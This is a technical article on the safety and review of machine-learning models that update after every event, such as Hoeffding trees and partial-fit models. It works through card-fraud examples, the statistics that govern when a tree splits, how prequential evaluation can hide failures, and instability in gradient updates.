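# Safety of machine-learning models that update after every event: Hoeffding trees, partial-fit models and the problem of review

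## What per-event learning is and how it differs from scheduled retraining

Per-event learning trains a machine-learning model while it is in use. The model makes a prediction, waits for the true answer, adjusts itself slightly using that one example, and goes on to the next. Engineers also call this online, incremental or stream learning. In scheduled retraining, which is more usual, a team collects data for a day or a month, fits a new model to it, tests the new model and replaces the old one with it. The model does not change between replacements.

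The two main kinds of per-event learner are Hoeffding trees and partial-fit models. A Hoeffding tree is a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in an answer, and it adds a branch once enough examples have arrived to satisfy a statistical bound. A partial-fit model, named after the `partial_fit` method in the Python library scikit-learn, is usually a weighted sum of the inputs whose weights change slightly with each example. Both pose the same safety problem because they keep changing after any test, so nobody has tested the exact version in use. Scheduled retraining leaves time to test a model before it affects anyone.

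### The update loop

A bank might use a model to screen card payments. Each payment is an event, made up of an input (amount, merchant, country, time since the last purchase) and, eventually, a label that marks it as fraudulent or genuine.

1. A payment arrives.
2. The model predicts whether it is fraud.
3. The bank acts on the prediction by approving the payment, declining it or asking the cardholder to confirm.
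4. The label arrives.
5. The system updates the model from that one payment and its label.
6. The system discards the payment.

Per-event learning takes only a few lines of code. The introduction to *River*, online-ml's Python library for this kind of learning, trains a phishing-website detector by calling `predict_one`, updating a running score and calling `learn_one` for each website in turn.

Step 4 is the slow one because labels can take time to arrive. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (Amekoe, Lebbah and colleagues, 2024), a study partly from the French banking group BPCE, points out that a bank often learns whether a card payment was fraudulent only after days or weeks, unless the cardholder notices a problem and reports it at once. The bank has to store the payment until then. Fraud tends to surface quickly, while most genuine payments are labelled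 genuine only after a fixed period has passed.

If a million labels arrive each day, which is not many for a large bank, the model goes through a million versions a day, or about twelve a second. Consecutive versions barely differ, because an event usually just adds to a few counts in a Hoeffding tree, leaving every prediction unchanged, or slightly changes the weights in a partial-fit model. But the changes add up, and no version lasts long enough for anyone to examine it. Even during a ten-second test, the model would be updated more than a hundred times.

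### The retraining pipeline

The same bank could instead freeze its model and replace it every night. Google Cloud's *MLOps*, a guide to running machine-learning systems, describes a pipeline that gathers fresh labelled data and checks it. If the data contain unexpected features or values, the run stops so that people can investigate. Otherwise the pipeline trains a new model, tests it on data held out from training and compares its score with the current model's. It also checks performance across segments, because a model with a better overall average can still vary widely between customer regions. The new model then handles a small share of live traffic, known as a canary deployment, before it handles all traffic. A stored pointer to the previous model lets the team switch back to it.

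Pipelines of this kind reserve human approval for consequential cases, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026). None of the engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) reported a scientific procedure for choosing how often to retrain. One team started each run when the previous one finished, every three to four hours.

A nightly schedule does not guarantee careful review, but it gives the bank one fixed model a day, which staff can test for hours and replace with yesterday's if it performs worse. Per-event learners normally lack these safeguards. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, observe that Hoeffding trees and similar adaptive learners have no way to detect or reverse an update that made the model worse. Engineers have to add these abilities themselves, by keeping frozen copies of the model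 and requiring a changed model to pass tests.

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) calls periodic retraining the de facto industrial standard and notes that many deployments combine full retrains with small updates in between.

### Why anyone updates after every event

Learners that take examples one at a time go back at least to the 1980s, when Schlimmer and Granger built STAGGER to study concepts that change over time. Domingos and Hulten introduced the Hoeffding tree in 2000 in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams*, arguing that time and memory had become scarcer than data. Retail chains, telephone companies and banks were already recording millions of transactions a day, more than the software of the time could use. The Hoeffding tree learner reads each example at most once, spends a small constant amount of time on it and never needs to store it. It always has a usable model. Earlier incremental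 methods were slow or depended heavily on the order of the examples, and some might never recover from unlucky early examples.

Besides its speed and memory advantages, per-event learning can protect privacy, because a learner that discards its events leaves no archive to steal. It can also adapt sooner when conditions change. A retrained model takes time to fit and deploy, and the old one stays in use meanwhile. If a fraud ring changes its methods at noon, a model retrained nightly cannot respond until the following day, while a per-event learner can start adjusting as soon as the first labels arrive.

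For card fraud, these arguments are weaker than they sound. The first labels may take weeks to arrive, and the bank has to store the events until then. Amekoe and colleagues add that the law requires banks to store transactions for months anyway. Read and Žliobaitė (2022) point out in *Learning from Data Streams* that data arriving as a stream can be stored and need not be learned from one event at a time. River's own developers ask whether a reader needs online learning and reply, "The answer is likely no." Whether it improves accuracy depends on the labels and on the model it is compared with, so it has to be measured.

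Mature tools exist for per-event learning. MOA, a long-established framework for stream learning, originated at the University of Waikato. River is a merger of two earlier Python packages, and CapyMOA, a newer Python library, runs about as fast as MOA, according to *CapyMOA* (2025). The general-purpose library scikit-learn offers `partial_fit` mainly for training on data too large for the computer's memory, according to its *Strategies to scale computationally*. The same method works equally well for updating a live model, and the call is the same in both cases.

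### Concept drift and model drift

A fraud model can go wrong because the world changed or because the model did. Concept drift is a change in the world that alters the relation between inputs and labels. Write *x* for the features of a payment and *y* for its label. The data at time *t* follow a joint distribution that splits into two factors:

P_t(x, y) = P_t(y | x) · P_t(x)

If the first factor changes, the correct answer for the same payment changes. For example, small purchases at petrol stations were harmless last month, but now a gang is using them to test stolen cards. Researchers call this real drift, or concept drift in the strict sense. If only the second factor changes, which is called virtual drift, the mix of payments shifts but each kind stays as risky as before, as when holidays bring more purchases abroad.

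Changes in the inputs can increase a model's errors even when the true rule linking inputs to outcomes stays the same. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) gives a convincing example in which payments start to cluster where the model had few examples and so only a rough boundary between fraud and genuine payments. IEEE's overview *Concept drift* holds instead that only real drift, a change in the rule itself, harms predictions.

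Industry uses "model drift" to mean the loss of performance that follows from changes in the data, as defined in IBM's *What is model drift?* (Holdsworth, Belcic and Stryker, 2024). By that definition, a model can drift even if its parameters stay fixed. For a model that updates itself, it is more useful to define model drift as a change in the model's own behaviour through its updates, whether or not the world has changed. A frozen model cannot drift in this sense, though its performance can still fall as the data change.

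When a per-event learner works as intended, its model drift follows the concept drift. The dangerous case is model drift without concept drift. Suppose a payment processor starts sending a bank amounts in the wrong currency. Errors rise, and the learner adjusts to fit the corrupted feed. Sadeghian and colleagues describe adapting to such a fault as an error rather than a repair, and they stress that corruption and real drift can look alike when a monitor tracks only the error rate. The bank therefore needs more than the error rate to determine whether rapid adaptation is improving or damaging the model.

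### What it means for such a model to be stable

"Stable" has at least three meanings for a model that keeps changing, and a model can pass on one and fail on another.

A model is numerically stable if its parameters stay bounded. In a partial-fit model, the size of each correction usually grows with the size of the input, so a payment recorded in cents instead of euros can make the weights badly wrong. If each correction overshoots by more than the last, the weights grow until they overflow. A Hoeffding tree mostly keeps counts, so it is much less prone to this problem.

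Statistical stability means that one event changes the model little. If two copies of the fraud model process the same million payments, except that one payment is mislabelled for the second copy, a statistically stable learner will produce copies that still give almost the same answers. According to scikit-learn's documentation, the perceptron, an old and simple linear classifier, remains sensitive to badly labelled examples even after many events, while models trained by stochastic gradient descent (small corrective steps that usually shrink over time) are more robust. The same documentation warns that these more robust models also give less weight to correct but unusual examples that come late, which in the bank's case could be a new kind of fraud in month six.

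Behavioural stability means that the same input keeps getting the same answer. Domingos and Hulten supply a measure for it, although they devised it to compare their tree with one fitted to all the data at once. Their extensional disagreement between two trees is the probability that the two give different answers for a randomly drawn example:

Δ(M₁, M₂) = Σ_x P(x) · 1[M₁(x) ≠ M₂(x)]

Here the last factor is 1 when the answers differ and 0 otherwise. If M₁ is this morning's model and M₂ is this evening's, we can run both on the same file of payments, and the share of answers that changed estimates how far behaviour has moved. The measure weights inputs by how common they are, so if one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a model could reverse its answer on every fraudulent payment and still show a disagreement of only 0.1%.

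Under concept drift some answers ought to change, so a perfect score on behavioural stability is not the goal. Cossu and colleagues use "stability" in a fourth sense, the retention of old knowledge, and contrast it with plasticity, the ability to learn new things.

### What counts as unsafe

A rise in a classifier's average error rate is primarily a quality problem. The safety problem is concentrated harm that barely changes that average. A fraud model may stop recognising one uncommon, expensive kind of theft, or it may decline cards from customers in one region week after week while the overall figures hold steady. A model that controls equipment may wrongly open a valve or change a dose before anyone can step in, and some physical errors, unlike a declined card, cannot be undone.

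### Test-then-train evaluation and its blind spot

A per-event learner has no natural test set, because every event is also training data. The usual solution, called test-then-train or prequential evaluation, is to use each event first for testing and then for training. The model predicts, the label arrives, the system scores the prediction, and then the model learns from the event, so it makes each prediction before seeing the label. After *n* events, the running accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by *n*.

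Testing the model on each event before it learns from that event is a fair test of the learning process, but a much weaker measure of the model now in service. The average covers *n* different versions, each tested on a single event. It also includes mistakes made when the model had hardly learned anything, so *Online Machine Learning in Big Data Streams* (2018) describes it as a pessimistic estimate. The common remedy is to average over a sliding window of recent events or to give older scores less weight; some writers reserve the word "prequential" for these variants. Neither remedy corrects for label delay. If labels take three weeks to arrive, today's score describes the versions that were making predictions three weeks ago.

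Rare classes cause worse trouble. Fraud made up less than 0.10% of the roughly 6.5 million bank transfers that Amekoe and colleagues studied. At a round rate of one in a thousand, a day's million payments would contain 1,000 frauds. If a run of bad updates taught the model to approve everything, it would miss all of them.

| | Before the bad updates | After |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, out of 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
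| Genuine payments flagged by mistake | 1,200 | 0 |
| Wrong answers in a million | 1,400 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.86% | 99.90% |

The model has become useless and its score has gone up. A sliding window only makes the improvement show sooner.

Scoring each class separately exposes the failure. MOA's *Classification*, a textbook chapter on stream learning, gives a milder example, in which a classifier gets 85 of 100 examples right but only 58.8% of the smaller class. It lists the geometric mean of the accuracies on each class as one measure. For the fraud model in the table, this mean falls from about 89% to zero. But separate scores need enough rare events to average over, and these arrive slowly. With one fraud per thousand payments, about 999 of every thousand model versions are tested only on a single genuine payment.

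## How a Hoeffding tree grows and how far its splits can be trusted

A Hoeffding tree starts as a single leaf and grows by turning leaves into tests. Domingos and Hulten used a statistical bound to decide how many events a leaf needs before it becomes a test, and they proved that the tree would come close to the one a conventional learner would build from unlimited data. The algorithm is still the usual starting point for ensembles (groups of trees that vote on each answer), according to *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (Assis, Barddal and Enembreck, 2026). But the proof has gaps, which matter to anyone relying on a tree that nobody reviews between events.

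### From one payment to a new branch

Each leaf in the bank's fraud tree stores its statistics as a table of counts. The table records how many payments of each class have reached the leaf with each value of each attribute. With d attributes, v values per attribute and c classes, it holds d × v × c counts, however many payments reach the leaf. The table represents a numerical attribute, such as the amount, as a set of yes/no tests, for example "below 50 euros?".

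When a labelled payment arrives, the learner works through these steps.

1. It routes the payment from the root down to a leaf.
2. It adds the payment to that leaf's counts and relabels the leaf with whichever class is now in the majority there.
3. If 200 new payments have reached the leaf since the last check, and the leaf holds payments of both classes, it computes the information gain of every candidate test from the counts.
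4. It takes the two candidates with the highest gains and subtracts one gain from the other.
5. If the gap exceeds a bound, ε, and the best candidate also beats not splitting at all, it replaces the leaf with that test and adds an empty leaf for each outcome.

The basic algorithm runs the check after every event. VFDT (Very Fast Decision Tree), the working system that Domingos and Hulten built, checks less often because a single event rarely changes the outcome. When they set it to check after every event, accuracy rose by 1.1% and the run took 3.8 times as long.

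Information gain measures how well a test separates the classes. It starts from entropy, which for a fraud share p is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 0 bits when all payments belong to one class and 1 bit when the two classes are equally common. The gain of a test is the leaf's entropy minus the average entropy of its branches, with each branch weighted by its number of payments.

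Suppose a leaf that collects risky payments has received 400 of them, 40 fraudulent. Its entropy is 0.469 bits. Two candidate tests lead the field:

| | "Bought abroad?" | "Bought at night?" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 36 frauds in 80 payments | 26 frauds in 200 payments |
| No | 4 frauds in 320 payments | 14 frauds in 200 payments |
| Information gain | 0.193 bits | 0.007 bits |

The gap is 0.186 bits. Whether that is enough for a split depends on the bound.

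### The Hoeffding bound

Hoeffding's inequality concerns the average of n independent observations of some quantity. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average lies no more than ε below the observed one, where

ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

In the tree, n is the number of events the leaf has counted. R is the range of the quantity, which for information gain is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, so R = 1 for two classes, fraud and genuine. The user chooses δ, the accepted probability of picking the wrong test at a node. Domingos and Hulten reasoned that if the observed gap is larger than ε, the true gap is above zero and the leading candidate is the best.

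They used δ = 10⁻⁷ in their experiments, one chance in ten million, for which ln(1/δ) is about 16.1. At the first check, after 200 payments, ε is 0.20. If the proportions in the table already held then, the gap of 0.186 would be slightly smaller than ε and the leaf would not split. At 400 payments ε is 0.14, so the leaf splits on "bought abroad?".

Because ε is inversely proportional to the square root of n, a gap half as large takes four times as many events to confirm. Lowering δ requires far fewer extra events. A gap of 0.1 clears the bound after 346 events when δ is one in a thousand and after 691 when δ is one in a million. The bound holds whatever distribution produced the observations, but it therefore needs more events than a bound built for a known distribution.

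### The tie rule does most of the splitting

Sometimes two candidate tests are almost equally good, and the gap between them would take a very long time to exceed the bound, ε. Waiting seems wasteful because either test would do, so VFDT has a tie threshold, τ. Once ε falls below τ, the leaf splits on the test that is currently ahead, whatever the gap. Domingos and Hulten set τ to 0.05.

| Events at the leaf | Check | ε with two classes |
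|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1st | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 5th | 0.09 |
| 3,200 | 16th | 0.0502 |
| 3,400 | 17th | 0.0487 |

With two classes, ε falls below 0.05 at 3,224 events, so the 17th check splits the leaf even when no candidate is clearly better. With ten classes, R rises to log₂ 10, about 3.32, and the forced split happens at about 35,600 events.

The tie rule can produce most of a Hoeffding tree's splits, and the splits it produces have not passed the Hoeffding test. When Domingos and Hulten switched the rule off on one synthetic dataset, the tree reached only 65 nodes and 72.9% accuracy, compared with about 8,000 nodes and 86.9% with the rule on. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi (2017), in *Confidence Decision Trees via Online and Active Learning for Streaming Data*, left the rule out of their experiments because they had seen it cause most splits.

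The problem is worse for a rare class. At the bank's overall rate of one fraud in a thousand payments, the entropy at the root is 0.011 bits, and no test can gain more than that. Even if one test separated the classes perfectly and the others gained nothing, the tree would need about 62,000 payments to satisfy the bound. The tie rule forces a split at 3,400, when the root has received three or four frauds on average. The tree therefore chooses its first test, which every later payment passes through, from a handful of frauds and without satisfying the bound.

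An engineer can lower τ, though this slows growth everywhere else in the tree. At 0.01, the forced split comes after about 80,600 payments, including some 80 frauds. At a million labels a day, the bank would collect that many payments in roughly two hours.

### What the original proof promised

Domingos and Hulten compared their tree with an ideal one, DT*, which a batch learner would build if it could choose the truly best test at every node from infinite data. Besides the share of differing answers, they used a stricter measure, the probability Δᵢ that an event takes a different path through the two trees. For a Hoeffding tree HT after unlimited events they proved

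E[Δᵢ(HT, DT*)] ≤ δ / p

Here p is the leaf probability, the chance that an event reaching any given level of the tree ends in a leaf there. At each node, the learner picks a different test from the ideal tree's with probability at most δ, so an event that passes through i nodes meets a different test with probability at most iδ. The average path is 1/p nodes long, so this probability, averaged over all events, is at most δ/p. With δ at one in a million and p at 0.01%, which means a very large tree, the two trees would send at most 1% of events along different paths.

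Domingos and Hulten state several assumptions behind this guarantee. The events must arrive in random order from a distribution that does not change. All candidates below the top two must be so much worse that they can be ignored. The gain at a leaf must behave like an average over the leaf's events. The theorem also covers only the basic algorithm, without the tie rule that produces most of the splits in a real tree.

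The assumption that the distribution stays fixed fails for fraud because fraudsters change their methods. The events are not independent either, since a gang that tests stolen cards makes dozens of related purchases in an hour. Ta and Vu (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Computing Decision Tree Splits in Data Streams*, prove without assuming independence that one pass over the data and a small memory are enough to find a split within a chosen error of the best one. But their result covers only the events that have already arrived. It doesn't address when a tree should commit to a split that will be applied to future payments.

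### Information gain is not an average

The assumption about averages also fails, even on perfectly stable data. Hoeffding's inequality needs n separate observations whose mean is the quantity of interest. Classification accuracy meets this requirement because each event is classified either correctly or incorrectly, but entropy depends on the proportions in the whole group and can't be split into one value per payment. A single payment is either fraudulent or genuine, so its own entropy is zero. The average of these zeros is zero, yet the leaf in the example has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

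The observed gain also tends to exceed the true gain, because chance differences between branches make a useless test look slightly informative. For a useless yes/no test the excess is only about 0.004 bits after 200 events, but it grows with the number of values an attribute can take and is about twenty times as large for 21 values. An attribute with many values, such as the merchant's category, can therefore be favored because of noise.

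Matuszyk, Krempl and Spiliopoulou showed in *Correcting the Usage of the Hoeffding Inequality in Stream Mining* that the stream learners of the time violated the inequality's prerequisites. They replaced information gain with classification error, which is an average, so the inequality applies. They wanted a reliable error bound rather than better accuracy. But classification error can miss a useful split, as it does in the fraud leaf. Before a split, the leaf answers "genuine" for everything and makes 40 errors. After a split on "bought abroad?", genuine payments are still the majority in both branches, so the errors are 36 plus 4, again 40. The split doesn't reduce the classification error, even though it gathers 90% of the frauds into a fifth of the payments. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi report that this criterion generally performs poorly in practice.

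Other researchers kept information gain and changed the inequality. One replacement uses McDiarmid's inequality, which also applies to functions that are not averages. In the form that De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi quote, it multiplies ε by a factor that is already about 85 for two classes and 1,000 events. With δ = 10⁻⁷, a leaf would need about 130,000 events before ε fell below 1 bit, the largest gain possible with two classes. De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi also point out that the bound limits only how far the observed gain is from its expected value, so it does not correct for the bias.

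Their own bounds also deal with the bias and correct a mistake in the original test. Each of the two gains has its own margin of error ε, so the margins overlap until the gap exceeds 2ε. This correction alone quadruples the number of events needed. A gap of 0.1 exceeds ε after 806 events but exceeds 2ε only after 3,224.

The new bounds are sound but very conservative. For the Gini index, another common measure of how mixed the classes are, the largest possible gap between two tests is 0.5. By the formula of De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi, with δ = 10⁻⁷, a leaf needs about 3,900 events before even that gap is enough to justify a split. In their experiments they therefore multiplied a simplified version of the bound by a constant tuned separately for each dataset, and the best value was typically around 0.005. The tuned trees were more accurate than standard Hoeffding trees with the same number of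 leaves, on average over 1,000 synthetic streams. That is good evidence for the shape of their bound, which makes splitting harder as a leaf's depth and the number of attributes increase, but the proof does not cover a bound shrunk about two-hundredfold.

Software also departs from the theory in how it measures the gap between the top two candidates. When this gap is the observed quantity, Hoeffding's inequality requires the average of all the gaps computed so far, with n as the number of gaps. Manapragada, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent and Unspecified Behaviors in Streaming Decision Trees*, found that both MOA and the original VFDT code use only the latest gap and set n to the number of events. After 2,000 events and ten checks, n = 10 gives an ε of 0.90, while n = 2,000 gives 0.06. The shortcut is reasonable on stable data, where the gap settles down. Under concept drift, the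 latest gap can swing widely while n stays large, so the tree accepts a new test sooner than the theory would allow. On their synthetic drifting streams, accepting tests early helped more often than it hurt, with 19 wins to 10 losses, but the result was not conclusive.

In *New splitting criteria for decision trees in stationary data streams*, Jaworski, Duda and Rutkowski (2017) call Hoeffding trees effective in practice but "a purely heuristic procedure". That seems fair, because the formula for ε works well as a rule for how long to wait before splitting, but its δ is not the probability of a wrong split.

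### Checking again and again

Even if all of that were repaired and each check had an error probability of exactly δ, another problem would remain. The bound covers a single check on a sample whose size was fixed in advance, but the learner checks every 200 events and splits the first time the result is favourable. Similarly, someone who keeps tossing a fair coin until heads are well ahead will eventually conclude, wrongly, that the coin is biased. Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026), in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, argue that no earlier repair accounted for this, and that the probability of a false split can rise to one.

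How much repeated checking matters depends on the settings. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and τ = 0.05, a two-class leaf gets at most 17 checks before the tie rule applies. Their error probabilities add up to at most 1.7 in a million, which is harmless. But De Rosa and Cesa-Bianchi found that the standard tree performed best on their datasets with δ at about 0.01 and the tie rule off. At that δ, the allowed errors add up to one after a hundred checks, so the bound no longer limits the chance of a wrong split. The repeated-checking objection is therefore correct in theory and serious for trees with a large δ, but under the usual settings the tie rule is the larger weakness.

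### Testing a split in shadow

Amoukou and colleagues at J.P. Morgan replace the whole test. They test whether a candidate split is better than leaving the leaf alone, rather than whether it is the best of all candidates. Their method stays valid however often anyone checks the results.

When the learner proposes a split, the leaf goes on answering as before. Beside it the learner runs a shadow version in which the split has already happened and each branch keeps its own class proportions. The shadow version affects no decisions. For each payment that reaches the leaf, both versions predict before the label arrives, and the learner then scores both predictions with a loss between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The difference

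Δₜ = loss of the unsplit leaf − loss of the shadow split

is positive when the split would have done better on that payment.

An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the split. Before each payment the gambler picks a fraction βₜ between 0 and 1, and afterwards the stake becomes

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ × (1 + βₜ Δₜ)

If the split never has a real advantage, no betting strategy can expect to profit. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1/α, at any time in an endless stream, is then at most α. The learner therefore commits to the split when the stake reaches 1/α, and it can check after every event without invalidating this bound.

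If a split reduces the loss by 0.1 on every payment and a gambler always bets a tenth of the stake, the stake grows by 1% each time. It reaches 20, the threshold for α = 0.05, after 302 payments, and ten million after 1,620. Real differences vary from payment to payment, so real tests take longer. The method avoids choosing a single betting fraction by spreading the initial stake over a grid of 100 fixed fractions and adding up the results.

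A tree runs many such tests, one for each candidate at each leaf, and they share a single error budget. Amoukou and colleagues give smaller portions to deeper leaves, to leaves that appear later at the same depth, and to later rounds of proposals. With a total α of 0.05 and ten candidates in the first round at the root, each candidate has to reach a stake of about 890. At the eighth leaf at depth three, each has to reach about 910,000. Because the stake grows exponentially, that thousandfold increase only about doubles the wait.

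The resulting tree has three proven guarantees. With probability at least 1 − α, it never makes a false split over its lifetime, even if the stream drifts and events depend on each other. If a split has a lasting advantage of size Δ, the tree adopts it after a finite time that grows roughly with log(1/α)/Δ². If the data are stable and independent and the loss function is convex, then with probability at least 1 − α the tree's expected loss never rises from one event to the next.

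A "false" split here means one that never had an expected advantage over the unsplit leaf. A mediocre split that beats not splitting can therefore pass, even when a far better candidate exists. The betting test also shows only that the advantage existed at some time. The split might have helped in March, when one gang was active, but have lost its value by the day the learner commits to it.

The result that loss never rises requires a different test, which tracks the average advantage since the test began and requires a safety margin. This test uses confidence sequences, which are error margins that stay valid at every moment. In the experiments, it committed to splits later than the betting test and performed slightly worse.

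The method can also be slow to respond when the data change. A candidate that is useless for months keeps losing stake. If a new kind of fraud then makes it valuable, the gambler has to win back the losses first, and the proof allows for a delay that grows with the length of the useless period. Amoukou and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this delay by holding part of the stake in reserve for fresh starts, but they did not test it.

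### How the shadow test performs

Amoukou and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data from a random tree with at most eight leaves, measuring errors on 200,000 separate examples. The ordinary Hoeffding tree abruptly lost accuracy several times, although the data distribution was stable, while both versions of the new tree improved steadily. The ordinary tree also made many more splits, whereas the new method kept to eight leaves, the size of the true tree. If that limit was set in advance, the new method had information that no deployed learner has.

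The new algorithm also lacks the ordinary one's tie rule, so part of the improvement may come from removing forced splits.

They then tested the trees on 12 streams, with ten runs on each. Six of the streams were classification tasks, including card fraud and network intrusion. The new single tree beat the Hoeffding tree on most streams, with the main exception being a dataset on the age of abalone. The best results on nearly all the streams came from an Adaptive Random Forest, a widely used ensemble of Hoeffding trees, in which they had replaced the Hoeffding trees with the new ones. However, they scored the classification streams by accuracy, which is a poor measure of how many frauds a model catches.

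On average, trees inside the new forest were the smallest of all the methods, but the new single tree tended to grow deeper than the Hoeffding tree. This makes it hard to argue that ordinary Hoeffding trees always split too soon, because on these streams a valid test often justified more depth than the old bound produced.

Testing every candidate in shadow takes time. On one synthetic stream with gradual drift, an update with this testing took 5.22 milliseconds on average, about 70 times the Hoeffding tree's 0.074. On the network-intrusion stream the two were almost equal, at 0.020 and 0.017 milliseconds. Even at 5.22 milliseconds each, about 190 updates fit in a second, and the bank needs about twelve.

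### What a wrong split costs

Splits in the basic Hoeffding tree are permanent. Manapragada and colleagues explain that once a leaf has become a test, the node only passes events down to its branches and keeps no statistics that could reveal a mistake. The new leaves start with empty statistics. Later designs can revise old tests. For example, the tree in *Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (2018) revisits each test and compares it with the current best candidate.

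A tree can recover from a wrong test, because the leaves below it can still split on the right one, but each leaf has to do so using only the payments that reach it. If the root of the fraud tree splits on the uninformative "paid on an even date?", half the payments go each way, and each branch needs enough of them to select "bought abroad?" separately. The tree ends up with two copies of the useful test and needs about twice as many payments to get there. Each further wrong test above a leaf halves the number of payments reaching it again.

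With enough data this hardly matters. At very large sample sizes the Hoeffding tree did slightly better than the new trees on the stable synthetic data. Amoukou and colleagues attribute this to its many splits, since a finer partition fits the underlying pattern more closely whatever the quality of each test. A bank always has plenty of genuine payments but few frauds, and examples of a new kind of fraud are scarcest when the bank most needs its model to learn it. A tree that has divided its payments among hundreds of leaves may send each leaf one example of the new fraud, too few to change any leaf's prediction.

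Unnecessary splits also use up memory. When VFDT reaches its memory limit, it deactivates the least promising leaves, which still make predictions but stop collecting the counts they need to split. Domingos and Hulten rank leaves by the share of events that reach each leaf multiplied by its error rate. VFDT can reactivate a leaf if its rank improves, although this option was off in the published experiments.

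VFDT ranks leaves by how many errors they make, regardless of what those errors cost. Out of every million payments, one leaf might miss 20 frauds of 10,000 euros each and another might miss 100 frauds of 10 euros each. VFDT would deactivate the first leaf, even though its errors cost the bank 200,000 euros and the second leaf's cost only 1,000.

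## How a partial-fit model moves with each event and when it becomes unstable

Each event changes a partial-fit model, which has no splits, by an amount that depends on the error, the input and the learning rate. A single very large input can therefore undo what the model has learned. In some versions, a quiet period makes the model change too much in response to the events that follow.

### One event, step by step

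Logistic regression is a common partial-fit model for yes/no questions. It turns the weighted sum of the inputs, written w·x, into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

When the label y arrives (1 for fraud, 0 for genuine), the learner computes the log loss, which is large when the model gave the right answer a low probability. The gradient of that loss, the direction in which it rises fastest, is (p − y)x. The learner takes a small step the other way, with learning rate η:

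w ← w − η (p − y) x

Suppose the bank's model has a single feature, the amount, with weight w = 0 and learning rate η = 0.1. A fraudulent one-euro purchase arrives, but the payment processor has recorded it in cents, so x = 100.

1. The sum w·x is 0, so p = 0.5.
2. The gradient is (0.5 − 1) × 100 = −50.
3. The new weight is 0 − 0.1 × (−50) = 5.

The next one-euro purchase is recorded correctly, as x = 1, and the model gives it a fraud probability of 0.993. If the processor had recorded the earlier purchase in euros, the weight would have moved to 0.05 and the probability would be 0.512.

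More data of the same kind does not help. If another payment with x = 100 turns out to be genuine, the weight falls by 10 to −5, and the next fraud with x = 100 sends it back to 5. Logistic regression limits each step because p − y always lies between −1 and 1. A model trained on squared error has no such limit. If it keeps receiving the same input x, each update multiplies the distance between the weight and its best value by 1 − ηx², so the update is stable only if ηx² stays below 2. For x = 1 the factor is 0.9 and the error shrinks. For x = 100 it is −999, and the weight overflows the computer's number format after about a hundred events, or nine seconds at the bank's twelve updates a second.

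### Scaling, clipping and regularisation

Engineers have three usual safeguards, and they do different things to the same event:

| Safeguard | Weight after the event | Score for x = 1 | Score for x = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Divide every input by 100 | 0.05 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| Clip the gradient at 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.99995 |
| Regularisation, α = 0.0001 | 5 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

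Feature scaling does the most to prevent instability. Scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent* guide recommends scaling each feature to the range 0 to 1 or −1 to 1, or standardizing it to mean 0 and variance 1. The same scaling must be applied at prediction time.

Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient, so no event can move the weights by more than η times the cap. It doesn't correct the scale of the input, so the clipped model still gives the payment with x = 100 a probability close to 0 or 1. Clipping also shortens the steps for correct but unusual events. Version 1.8 of the library added a more selective option, "passive-aggressive" updates, in which the step shrinks as the input grows. For the payment above, this rule would move the weight to 0.01, just far enough to satisfy its margin for that payment.

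Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. This limits slow growth but does almost nothing against a sudden jump. It changes nothing in the worked event, because the weight started at zero. Afterwards, at the library's default strength of 0.0001 and η = 0.1, the weight of 5 would take about 69,000 events to halve through the penalty alone.

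Scaling can also make the model unstable. A live stream has no finished dataset from which to compute a mean and standard deviation, so engineers often have the scaler update a running mean and standard deviation with each payment. Suppose the scaler has processed 10,000 payments with a mean of 60 euros and a standard deviation of 40. A 1,000-euro payment becomes (1,000 − 60)/40 = 23.5, and with a weight of 0.2 the model scores it 0.991. Then 100 payments arrive in cents instead of euros. The running mean rises to 119 and the standard deviation to 711, so the same 1,000-euro payment becomes 1.24 and scores 0.56 with the same weight.

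Changes in the scaler can make the model stop recognising large payments as suspicious even though its weights stay the same. An engineer who compared only the weights before and after would miss the change. Freezing the scaler avoids this, but the scale then goes out of date as amounts change. Either way, a snapshot of the model has to include the scaler, or the restored weights will be applied to inputs on the wrong scale.

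### A falling learning rate and a constant one

The simplest partial-fit model is a single number that estimates how often something happens. After each event it moves a fraction η of the way towards the label, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the number estimates the share of fraud in a group of payments, and the true share suddenly rises from 10% to 50%.

| Learning rate | Typical error while the share is stable | Events needed to get halfway to the new share |
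|---|---|---|
| 1/t, after a million events | 0.03 percentage points | 1,000,000 |
| Constant 0.001 | 0.7 percentage points | 693 |
| Constant 0.1 | 6.9 percentage points | 7 |

With a learning rate of 1/t, where t counts the events so far, the estimate is the average of everything seen. It becomes very precise and then practically stops learning. With a constant rate, the model keeps responding but never settles, because each new label moves it no matter how much data it has already seen.

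The default schedule in scikit-learn is of the falling kind. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *SGDClassifier*, the rate is

η = 1 / (α (t + t₀))

where α is the regularisation strength and t₀ an offset that matters only early on. With α at its default of 0.0001, the bank's model would have a rate of about 0.01 after its first day and 0.0001 after a hundred days. The counter t keeps rising from one call of `partial_fit` to the next, which is why unusual examples that come late carry so little weight: a new kind of fraud that appears on day 100 moves the weights a hundredth as far as it would have on day one. A team that wants the model to keep adapting has to select the constant schedule and accept the permanent noise.

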